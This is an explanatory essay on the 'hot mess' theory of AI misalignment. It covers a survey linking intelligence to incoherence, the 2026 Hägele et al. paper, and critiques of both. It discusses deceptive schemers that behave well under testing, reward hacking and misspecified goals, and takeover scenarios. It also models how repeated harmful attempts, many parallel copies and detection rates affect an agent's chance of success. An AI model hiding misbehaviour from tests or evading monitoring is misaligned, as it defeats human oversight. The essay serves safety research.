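Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 people he knew, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them chose 60 entities in total, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also chosen the organisms.

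He took some care to avoid steering the results. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, he shuffled the list for each of them, and he asked each about only one of the two qualities so that nobody would think about how they were related. The intelligence raters were to judge what an entity was capable of, ignoring how well it used its abilities. The coherence raters received one question phrased in three ways:

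- How well can the entity's behaviour be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

When he averaged the rankings, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent. This held separately among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models.

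Comparisons between categories were harder to interpret. The raters judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same rated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this, since greater intelligence persists only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. But at least one rater had ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every person, because organisations are made of people and there was no other obvious way to compare them.

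The intelligence raters largely agreed with one another, but the coherence raters' rankings often differed widely from one another. The trend was still larger than the error bars, so this disagreement alone doesn't explain it. But the disagreement makes it unclear what the raters were measuring, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

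### What the raters may have been judging

The survey measured opinions about intelligence and coherence, and several commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposed other explanations for the pattern. One is that the raters were judging simplicity. A ball rolling down a hill seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy. An oak tree is also easier to describe than a rat, so it may seem more coherent, but it has far fewer ways to get what it needs. For example, it could not pull a lever to get water.

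The wording of the question may have encouraged this. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the first two phrasings suggest something that wants one specific thing, while the third is about whether its parts work against each other. A woman who runs a bakery, sings in a choir and campaigns for a new bridge is hard to describe with one simple goal, even if none of these activities interferes with the others, so one rater might place her near the bottom of the list and another near the top.

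Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that clever behaviour may also look incoherent to people who don't understand it. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of the things a crow does. A commenter added that a more capable agent has more options, so the gap between the best it could do and what it usually does is larger. A person who runs the heater with a window open looks foolish because they could have closed it, while a thermostat that heats the same room merely looks limited, though it wastes the same amount of heat.

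One commenter suggested that the results for organisations could come from how the list was made. Someone asked to name organisations will probably think of famous ones, and an organisation can become famous by being clever or by being well coordinated. Those that are neither don't come to mind. Among famous organisations, the cleverer ones will therefore tend to be less well coordinated, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organisations in general. The commenter did not think this explained the results for animals and plants.

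Even if the ratings were accurate, we might learn little from them about superintelligence. Another commenter expected agents to start making themselves more coherent only when they were fairly intelligent, more so than the average person, so a trend among ants, companies and image classifiers would not show whether this happens. A reader of Jakub's notes objected that developers produce AI in a very different way from how humans and animals came into being.

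Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the trend might break down. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as Omohundro had predicted. He thought people might do something like this when they form an organisation with a mission. It might also be easier for an AI than for a person, because engineers can modify a program more easily than a brain.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about future AI, although it makes it harder to assume that intelligence and single-mindedness go together. Sohl-Dickstein wanted researchers to replace the opinions with measurements. For an animal or a company, they could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or money, goes to activities not directly linked to survival or the company's mission. For a machine-learning model, they could test how much its performance varies with small changes to the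 task or to the random numbers used in training. The 2026 experiments on error-incoherence follow the same general approach, comparing repeated runs of one trained model.

### Language models as dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues added a more mathematical argument in 2026. A dynamical system is anything whose current state determines what it does next, possibly with an element of chance. A language model is one, because the text so far determines the probabilities for the next token, and each new token changes the text. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose every step tends to improve its score on some fixed measure. Language models don't start out as optimisers, so developers have to train them to act that way.

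A system's behaviour can be drawn as a map with an arrow at every point showing where the system will move from there. The system is an optimiser if there is a landscape on which all the arrows point downhill. If the arrows were drawn at random, some would almost certainly form a loop, and no landscape can slope downhill all the way round a loop. The academic who kept paying the dean to change professorships was in such a loop.

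Hägele and colleagues state that the optimisers of any fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that they take up none of the space of possible systems. Similarly, a line on a dartboard contains infinitely many points but takes up none of the board's area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it.

The difficulty also grows with the size of the system. In their summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues say that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. A map with ten positions along each dimension needs 100 arrows in two dimensions, 1,000 in three and a million in six. A model with broader abilities has more possible states and actions, so more arrows could point the wrong way.

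Errors also tend to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. An agent that emails the wrong client cannot unsend the message and has to continue from the situation it created.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM dismissed the measure-zero argument with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The reply pointed out that systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, so by the same reasoning nobody should expect a language model to write a correct sentence. The argument would matter if developers picked systems at random, but training is a directed search for useful behaviour. RobertM added that the leading AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods, which is the considerable effort that Hägele and colleagues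 say an optimiser would require.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that the comparison with English was correct and was his point. Almost every interesting property has measure zero, he argued, so developers have to work for each one. They have to train a system both to pursue a goal effectively and to pursue the right goal, and he saw no reason to assume that they will achieve effectiveness first.

With this answer, the argument still holds but is much weaker. If both properties are rare, their rarity doesn't show which one training will produce first. A system that learns the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing it will fail in scattered ways, while one that becomes an effective optimiser first may competently pursue the wrong goal. The mathematics alone doesn't show which outcome is more likely, so researchers have to settle the question by experiment.

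In at least one well-known case, an AI system became competent at the wrong thing. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mentioned an AI that learned to travel to the right in a platform game instead of going for the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels, so both goals earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran skilfully to the right. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a model trained to make no errors would be a perfect optimiser and would also match its training goal perfectly. But this AI could have performed perfectly in training and still have had the wrong goal for other levels.

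Another commenter wondered how anyone could expect agents to become less coherent when the industry is competing to make them work on longer and longer tasks. RobertM made a similar point about AI companies' efforts, and Sohl-Dickstein replied that this confuses how often a model fails with what its failures are like. AI companies try to reduce the total number of errors, but put little pressure on the balance between bias and variance. He expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes their developers trained them to achieve, and asks what will happen when they do fail.

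This claim is narrower than the one in his 2023 essay, which was that a more intelligent agent is likely to be a hotter mess in its behaviour generally. In the later version, an agent could do excellent work for months and still be evidence for the hot-mess view, provided its rare failures had nothing in common.

### Why scattered failures might do less harm

Sohl-Dickstein compares the risks from incoherent AI to industrial accidents and misinformation, and attributes existential risk only to AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal. He reasons that if an AI is mostly incoherent, any goal it acquires by mistake will differ from one copy of the model to the next, and the same copy may drop it later. But a takeover would probably require many steps and many copies working together.

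Suppose a company uses a thousand copies of a purchasing agent, and each copy makes an error that moves £1,000 of spending towards or away from one supplier. If the error is bias, every copy favours the same supplier, which gains £1 million. If the copies err independently and are equally likely to err in either direction, most of the errors cancel, and the net change is typically around £32,000. As the number of copies grows, the net change becomes a smaller share of the total amount moved.

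The calculation works only if the errors are independent and can cancel out. They may not be independent if the copies read each other's messages. Some errors also can't cancel out. If each of a thousand copies deletes a table from a different customer's database, a thousand tables are lost. Incoherence therefore protects people better against a coordinated plan than against damage in general.

An agent might choose a new harmful goal each day and pursue it competently until evening. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought such an agent would be unstable, because to end up with a new goal every day it would have to lose a lot of information about what it was doing the day before, and it would then flail instead of achieving much. Losing that information would make a plan that takes years less likely, although an agent could keep its goal in a notes file and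 reread it each morning.

The same commenter connected the hot-mess view to a common assumption in arguments for AI catastrophe, that a model's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. If so, a capable model in an unfamiliar situation should competently pursue the wrong goal, and its failures should be consistent. Highly varied failures would be evidence against this assumption, though the commenter was not sure how strong. Elsewhere in the discussion, the commenter suggested that it would be accurate to call the 2026 paper's evidence extremely weak.

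### Whether incoherence gives early warning

Sohl-Dickstein also thought incoherent AI was less likely to surprise people. A supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, and then turn against people. If models are instead incoherent, he wrote, "this will be obvious at every stage of development."

This is plausible for frequent failures. If a database agent deletes the table in one run out of ten, a company that tests it a hundred times will almost certainly find out. The company can then limit what the agent is allowed to delete, and other developers can learn from the problem before they build anything more powerful. But a company that knows its agent is erratic may still not know what it will do next, and a failure that occurs once in a million runs may not appear in testing.

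The essay also proposed a warning sign for the more frightening kind of misalignment. If intelligence and coherence began to increase together, researchers should worry that supercoherent systems were coming. To use this sign, they would need an agreed measure of coherence, which the survey did not provide. They would also need to rule out an AI that hides its coherence. RobertM complained that the 2026 paper practically assumed away deceptive schemers, AI systems that behave well while people are watching so that they can pursue other goals later. Such a system could look friendly and make only scattered mistakes during testing.

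Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it consistently brings about an outcome its makers did not want, which is bias. That is true of its behaviour as a whole, but researchers can calculate bias only from the behaviour they observe, and a schemer would try not to show the relevant behaviour in tests. Scattered errors in testing are therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

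Sohl-Dickstein still thought AI could end in catastrophe. He listed other scenarios that seemed to him at least as plausible as an accidental takeover, including a world war fought with AI-targeted weapons and a state that uses an obedient superintelligence to make everyone compliant forever. The first version of the 2026 summary, as quoted in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, also included the warning that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI". After RobertM's criticism, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

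### More work on what training rewards

The hot-mess view recommends that safety researchers put relatively more effort into reward hacking and goal misspecification, and relatively less into constraining a perfect optimiser. Hägele and colleagues explain why by splitting bias into two parts:

bias = bias from the training objective + bias in the training objective.

The first part is the gap between the model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. In the earlier example, a firm rewards its support agent for closing enquiries. If the agent regularly leaves finished enquiries open, that is the first gap, while closing enquiries without solving anything, because closing them earned the reward, is the second.

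As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should both shrink, because the model gets better at doing what its training rewarded. The second kind remains, because improving the model doesn't correct the firm's choice of reward. Hägele and colleagues worry that this second kind would come to make up most of the error wherever developers specify the objective badly. They believe the problem was negligible in their own test tasks, which had clear right answers.

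The prediction that AI will fail by accident therefore depends on good training objectives. With a bad objective, an agent would fail more consistently as it became more capable. The support agent, for example, would close unsolved enquiries more reliably. People who expect capable AI to be coherent have just as much reason to want better objectives, since a coherent agent will pursue a badly chosen goal more effectively. The two groups disagree more about how much effort to put into goals that nobody trained for, which proponents of the hot-mess view think are less likely to persist.

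## The view that a powerful AI is dangerous even if incoherent

The hot-mess view assumes that less coherent AIs are less dangerous, at least where a takeover is concerned. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer gwern replied to Sohl-Dickstein's essay that this assumption is false. He saw no point in arguing about whether the survey's raters were accurate, because he thought the essay's conclusion wouldn't follow even if smarter entities really were less coherent. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, considered this reply enough to refute the essay.

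### The comparison with amoebas

Gwern's rough summary of the essay's argument is that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, but more powerful agents are less coherent, so people are safe from a superintelligence. He thought the first premise was obviously wrong, and to show this he rewrote the essay with amoebas discussing humans. The amoebas worry that the owner of a food factory will tell a human to produce as much hygienic food as possible, and that the human will kill them with bleach and soap and cover the Earth in crops. But their survey finds that smarter entities are less coherent, so they conclude that humans are unlikely to do this.

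An amoeba is more coherent than a person, because it can do very few things and nearly all of them help it survive and reproduce, whereas a person can plan a diet in the morning and eat a whole cake in the evening. But a person who pours bleach down a drain kills amoebas without knowing they are there, and the amoebas' coherence doesn't protect them. Gwern also mentioned that he had accidentally broken thermostats that were perfectly coherent in regulating temperature, and that the US Congress, which ranks near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that Sohl-Dickstein has to obey.

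He also suggested why power and incoherence might increase together. Complicated behaviour has drawbacks, including more ways to go wrong, and an amoeba would gain too little from it to make up for them. Humans accept the drawbacks because complexity gives them power over their surroundings. If so, the trend in the survey could be a side effect of growing power, which would give weaker creatures more reason to worry.

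The comparison shows that an incoherent agent can do great harm to a weaker one, but not that it will wipe the weaker one out. Gwern himself pointed out that amoebas live wherever people do, probably even inside people's bodies. A participant in another discussion of the hot-mess theory observed that people don't spend energy hunting down every ant. This participant thought a hot-mess superintelligence could still threaten humanity's existence, but mainly if people were a real threat to it.

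A reader of Jakub's notes made a closer comparison, between humans and gorillas. Humans control what happens to gorillas, even though humans often sabotage themselves and have no consistent policy toward them. Some people clear the forests where gorillas live, and others spend their careers protecting the animals.

Gwern compared the hot-mess argument to a common mistake about averages. An insurer that sells more policies can predict its losses more accurately as a percentage of its business, but its worst possible loss in pounds keeps growing. Similarly, if the purchasing agents in the earlier example each misdirect £1,000 in a random direction, the net error for a thousand agents is typically around £32,000, or about 3 percent of the money misdirected. For a million agents, it is around £1 million, though that is only 0.1 percent. Even if a larger share of the errors cancels out as AI systems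 multiply, the remaining harm can still grow.

### General competence

Another commenter on the essay accepted that intelligence and coherence are different, and proposed multiplying them. The commenter called the product general competence and suggested using it in place of "intelligence" in the classic arguments about AI risk, which would then survive Sohl-Dickstein's objection. Developers train their systems for general competence, and customers pay for it. The pressures towards coherence that Bales described would therefore not have to make an AI highly coherent, as long as they kept increasing its general competence.

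Lauro Langosco, an AI researcher, suggested setting coherence aside and asking how much influence a system has on its environment. He noted that humans may be incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never exist unless someone was trying to build them. He argued that a system with too much influence will kill people if it directs that influence towards an outcome people can't choose, even if its objectives are neither simple nor easy to understand. He also preferred the word "capability", meaning how good something is at getting more of what it wants in the real world, to "intelligence", which made him think of a mathematics professor.

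Langosco's argument still requires some coherence, because a system has to direct its influence somewhere. Jakub made a similar point when he imagined giving Congress, or a random person, the power to achieve almost anything. He thought either would seek power and resources effectively despite being a hot mess, so an AI would need only some coherence to do the same. Gwern's examples require even less, since a person with a bottle of bleach is dangerous to amoebas without having any plans for them.

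Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded much of this in the essay. He wrote that more intelligent entities might be less coherent and still achieve their objectives more effectively, because

effective capability ≈ total capability × share of it applied coherently.

Suppose an AI has a total capability of 10 on some scale and applies 80 percent of it coherently, which gives an effective capability of 8. If its successor has a total capability of 100 and applies only 30 percent of it coherently, the successor's effective capability is 30. The successor is much less coherent but nearly four times as effective. Effective capability falls only if the coherent share shrinks by a larger factor than total capability grows. If total capability doubles, for example, the share must fall by more than half.

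The survey can't show whether this happens, because it collected only rankings, which don't show whether one animal is 1 percent or 90 percent less coherent than another. Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could settle the question by measuring effective capability directly. He later said on Twitter, according to Jakub, that losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible.

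Gwern allowed that a weaker version of the hot-mess argument might be true, namely that an incoherent agent is less likely to harm weaker ones than its power alone would suggest. But someone who makes this argument has to say how much less likely, and show that existing estimates of the agent's power don't already include the effect. For instance, a test that counts the tasks an agent finishes already includes it, because the agent gets no credit for runs in which it got confused and strayed from the task.

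The same difficulty applies to forecasts of risk. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives rough guesses of the risk if a company took no special precautions against hidden misalignment. AI systems that make AI research three times faster would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5 percent for systems that make research ten times faster, and to 25 percent for systems that can do all of it without people. The essay calls these numbers very uncertain. They presumably already allow for some inconsistency in the systems, so a reader who reduced them further for incoherence might be counting it twice.

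The formula also leaves out the capability that an AI doesn't apply coherently, even though that capability may still affect the world. In the example, the successor has 70 units of capability that serve no consistent purpose, while the original AI had only 2. The product is therefore a reasonable measure of how well an AI can carry out a plan, but not of how much damage it might do by accident.

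### How errors add up in a long plan

The hot-mess view is most plausible for plans with many steps, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the agent has a 99 percent chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the steps are independent, the plan's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004 percent, even though the agent would seem very reliable to someone watching one step at a time.

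But small improvements in reliability let an agent complete much longer plans. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes a 100-step plan 90 percent of the time and a 1,000-step plan 37 percent of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent carry out a plan ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Customers want this improvement for ordinary work, and an agent that became reliable enough to finish a six-month software project would probably also be better at carrying out a six-month plan against its owners.

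The calculation assumes failures occur independently, but they may be concentrated in a few bad runs. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the agent has a 99.9 percent chance of completing each step, and that in the tenth it starts from a false premise and has only about a 91 percent chance. Its average reliability per step is still 99 percent, but it completes the 100-step plan in about 81 percent of runs, because most of its errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway.

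Two agents with the same average error rate can therefore differ greatly in what they can achieve. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers behind the 2026 paper said there were kinds of coherence they hadn't studied, including the consistency of errors within a single transcript. Error-incoherence compares separate runs, so it can't show whether a model's errors cluster within a single run.

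### Repeated attempts and detection

An agent whose plans usually fail can still be very dangerous if it can keep trying and one success is enough to do the harm. Suppose a plan works only 1 percent of the time, but the agent can make 300 independent attempts without penalty. The probability that every attempt fails is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent.

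Now suppose that each failure has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who then stops the agent for good. On each attempt, the agent has a 1 percent chance of success and a 4.95 percent chance of failing and being stopped. Otherwise, it tries again. The probability that it succeeds before anyone stops it is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17 percent.

Even with no limit on the number of attempts, a small chance of detection on each one lowers the agent's chance of eventually succeeding from near certainty to about one in six, because it makes only about 17 attempts on average before it succeeds or someone stops it.

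The table shows how the result changes with the chance of detection, for this plan and for the 100-step plan that works 37 percent of the time.

| Chance that a failure leads someone to stop the agent | Agent succeeds first, if the plan works 1% of the time | Agent succeeds first, if the plan works 37% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 17% | 92% |
| 50% | 2% | 54% |
| 100% | 1% | 37% |

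Inconsistency and detection protect people best together. An unreliable agent fails many times before it succeeds at a harmful task, which gives people many chances to catch it. A more reliable agent needs fewer attempts, so the same monitoring stops it much less often. This supports the hot-mess view as long as agents remain unreliable at such tasks and someone is watching for failures.

An agent can sometimes fail repeatedly with almost no consequences. If it has copied an encrypted file to its own computer, it can guess the password millions of times without anyone noticing. If it guesses the password to a bank account on the bank's website, the bank may lock the account after a few wrong tries. The agent's errors may be equally random in both cases, but they provide protection only when the bank limits the number of guesses.

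People also have to act on the failures they notice. The 5 percent in the calculation could mean that people notice half of the failures but stop the agent after only one in ten of those, perhaps because they mistake the rest for ordinary bugs. Jakub doubted Sohl-Dickstein's claim that incoherence would be obvious throughout development, and asked whether DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had been obviously incoherent at every stage. Even when people can see that an agent is erratic, they may keep using it because it is useful most of the time.

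Detection also works less well when many copies act at once. If 300 copies of an agent try the plan simultaneously, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and catching one copy afterwards doesn't undo what another has done. Redwood Research notes that people currently limit what AI systems may do and check their output, especially where mistakes would be serious. As the systems improve, it expects people to run them autonomously on a huge scale, with far more permissions, because this will be very productive. An AI would then have more chances to try something harmful, and people would be less likely to notice its failed attempts.

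The 95 percent figure depends on variation between attempts. If a plan fails because the agent misunderstands a lock in the same way every time, 300 attempts are no better than one. In bias and variance terms, repetition helps an agent overcome variance but not bias. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the number of desktop tasks the GPT-5 agent solved at least once was more than double the number it solved every time. This inconsistency is a serious defect for a user who needs the job done correctly the first time, but an advantage for an agent that needs to succeed only once at something harmful.

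### Correcting errors in mid-plan

People usually correct a mistake before it ruins their plan. Someone who takes a wrong turn on a long drive, for example, usually notices and turns round. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps leaves this out, because it assumes that any mistake ruins the plan. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its chance of completing the 100-step plan rises from 37 to 90 percent.

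A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that an intelligent agent might be able to live with its incoherence. It can use its limited effort either to become more coherent or to pursue what it wants with the mind it has. If it can keep the damage from its inconsistencies small, it may reasonably choose the latter. A more intelligent but less coherent agent could then permanently disempower a less intelligent but more coherent one without ever fixing its incoherence. The commenter wondered whether small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses of coherence, but offered this as a hypothesis without evidence. An agent with unlimited ambitions would have more reason to make itself coherent early, so that it could benefit later.

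An agent could also get help from copies of itself. Sohl-Dickstein speculated in his essay that an organisation's rules may let many people pursue a more coherent goal than any of them could alone, and that developers might benefit from building frameworks in which many models work together. Suppose three copies of the 99 percent agent vote on every step, and a step goes wrong only if at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, the group completes the 100-step plan about 97 percent of the time. Voting removes errors that differ from copy to copy, but not those that all the copies share. The higher a model's error-incoherence, then, the larger the share of its error that more copies can remove. Developers have good commercial reasons to use such voting, since it would also make the agent better at merging a customer's duplicate records.

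An agent can't always correct its errors. It must first notice them, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to do in its shortest vending run, and some steps can't be reversed. A coding agent can run tests after every change and restore a saved version when they fail, but an agent secretly planning a theft can't practice it openly.

The effect of self-correction also depends on what the agent checks its work against. If the database agent rereads its instructions after accidentally deleting a table, it may notice the mistake and restore the table from a backup. If the agent's notes contain a harmful goal, rereading them after a distraction would bring it back to that goal.

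## The view that unpredictability is itself the danger

An agent can do serious harm without a harmful goal if it sometimes acts erratically and has wide permissions. The database agent needs permission to change customer records, and the same login may also let it delete them. When it deletes the table, the company loses as much as it would to a saboteur. An agent that could only read the records might be just as erratic, but at worst it would produce a wrong report.

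Random errors can also be harder to manage than systematic ones. Suppose an agent always deletes the records of customers whose names contain an accent. Once staff notice the pattern, they can handle those customers themselves until someone fixes the fault. If the agent instead deletes one record in a thousand at random, staff have to check every record or accept the losses. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same lesson from aviation and nuclear power, and prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

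Making agents more reliable doesn't necessarily reduce harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If a developer cuts an agent's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and customers use it a hundred times as often, failures rise tenfold. The wider permissions that Redwood Research expects people to grant would also make each failure more damaging.

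Which model fails more often can depend on whether people count incoherent answers or missing refusals as failures. In the same paper's tests, about 6 percent of the outputs from one model, GPT-OSS, were gibberish. Another model, Gemma, produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse much more often than GPT-OSS, at a rate of about 14 percent.

### What testing cannot rule out

Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious throughout development, but testing reveals only failures that are fairly common. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.997^1000), so the tests rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the agent would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper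 limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level, so a developer would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

Some industries demand much lower rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for about 340 years without a catastrophe. Engineers met the same problem with conventional software. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* noted that the dependability required of the most critical programs is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

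The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use. A company that tests its agent on tidy records learns little about how it will handle messy ones, and an update to the model can make earlier results outdated.

A single output shows only whether the model misbehaved on that occasion. To get more information from each test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hadn't done so yet. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. When the queries are ranked by p, the score −log(−log p) of the query at the cutoff for the top 1/n increases roughly in a straight line with log n. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

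When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful, but a factor of ten could be the difference between one lost database a year and ten. The forecasts are also based on only ten scores, so they depend heavily on which queries are in the test.

A developer can also run a new model on a sample of real traffic before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested this method on several GPT-5 models, looking at misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. In the cases where the method could be compared with specially written test prompts, it correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common 92 percent of the time. But both methods measure kinds of misbehaviour that researchers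 already know to look for.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Biologists have a classic way to estimate the similar chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. They divide the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. In the same way, if 1,000 test sessions produced 50 kinds of failure that each appeared only once, the next session would have about a 5 percent chance of producing a new kind.

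That estimate applies when the tester fixes the number of sessions in advance. Real developers check results as they come in and stop when satisfied, so they can easily stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and it remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, a developer would have needed to label 3,045 sessions correctly before certifying that the chance was below 10 percent. Letting a language model do most of the labelling reduced the number of sessions needing a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

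A 10 percent chance of a surprise is high for an agent with access to the only copy of a company's records. The method also doesn't measure how bad the surprise would be, so a new way of misnaming a file counts as much as a new way of destroying one.

### Why irreversible actions rule out averaging

People can reduce random error in a model's answers by asking it the same question many times and averaging the results. Hägele and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, but they consider it impractical for agents because users usually can't undo an agent's actions between attempts. If an agent merges duplicate records correctly in nine runs and deletes the database table in the tenth, averaging the runs can't recover the table.

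Suppose an agent has one chance in 10,000 of deleting the table on each run, and the company runs it 100 times a day. That is 36,500 runs a year, and the chance that none of them deletes the table is about 2.6 percent. With good backups, the company can expect three or four deletions a year, each taking an afternoon to fix. Without backups, it will almost certainly lose the table for good.

Copies can still vote on each command before running it, as in the earlier calculation about long plans. But voting at every step takes a lot of computation, and voting only at dangerous steps requires someone to recognise them. Deleting a table looks dangerous, but renaming a file may look harmless even if a hospital's scheduling program depends on the old name. Companies can also make some actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted tables for 30 days, but this is harder with payments, emails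 and machinery.

### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

In 1979, human errors and technical malfunctions combined to nearly cause a disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), he summed up the case as "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He thought that in some systems, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are.

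*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) explains Perrow's theory using two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in unexpected ways and its operators get only indirect or ambiguous signs of what is happening. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly affects others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a replacement when a professor can't teach. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a fairly predictable order. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected serious accidents in such systems.

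A company could build such a system out of ordinary agents. Suppose the database agent wrongly merges the records of two clinics with the same name. A billing agent finds an unpaid invoice on the merged record and suspends the account. A delivery agent sees the suspension and cancels an order of medicines. At midnight, the backup program saves the merged record over the last correct copy. The first error is small, and each later step makes sense given the one before it. But nobody expected a clinic's name to affect its medicine order, and no step required human review.

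Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI is especially prone to accidents of this kind. Operators can't see why a neural network made a decision, and it may act too quickly for them to stop it. Safety measures can make matters worse by adding parts that may fail and encouraging people to take more risks. Maas also doubted that there would be many warnings, because operators of an opaque system may not recognize a near miss and so can't learn from it.

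Bianchi and colleagues judged in 2023 that AI models were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls and hands work to other agents is already much more tightly coupled than a chatbot whose answers a person reads.

Perrow's conclusion is controversial. Other researchers study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI must together work as an organisation of this kind in high-risk uses. Bianchi and colleagues were less hopeful because almost anyone can run an AI model, whereas few organisations can build a nuclear reactor, and most people who run models will not have the discipline of a reactor's operators.

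The history of accidents is inconclusive. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had described. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow attributed Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to serious managerial failures and did not consider them inevitable. If the best-known disasters had avoidable causes, better management could prevent many AI accidents too.

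It is also hard to make a system both less complex and less tightly coupled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. A company could give each task to a separate agent so that one failure doesn't stop the rest, but it would then have more interactions to understand.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends starting from hazards, which are system states that come before a loss, such as an agent having permission to delete the only copy of a table. Engineers can remove a hazard without predicting which error would have turned it into a loss. The paper criticizes AI developers for often confusing making a system work better with making it safer. An agent that merges records more accurately could still destroy them with a single error if it can delete the only copy.

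Perrow's theory supports the claim that AI can do great harm without a wrong goal, but it is not specifically about incoherence. Even if the billing and delivery agents behaved identically on every run, the clinic would still lose its medicines. Erratic agents add to the problem because they make more of the small errors that can start such chains of failures, and because operators can't learn how a system works if it behaves differently each time.

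### Three mechanisms behind incoherent failures

In 2026, one reader of the paper by Hägele and colleagues argued that its measure combines at least three mechanisms, which need different remedies.

An agent may lose track of earlier information. Suppose a user mentions at the start that a table called "archive" is the only copy of last year's orders, and hours later the agent deletes it to free up space. The warning is still in the record, but after thousands of lines of other text it no longer influences what the agent does. To test for this, researchers would replay a failed run with the warning repeated just before the decision and see whether the agent leaves the table alone.

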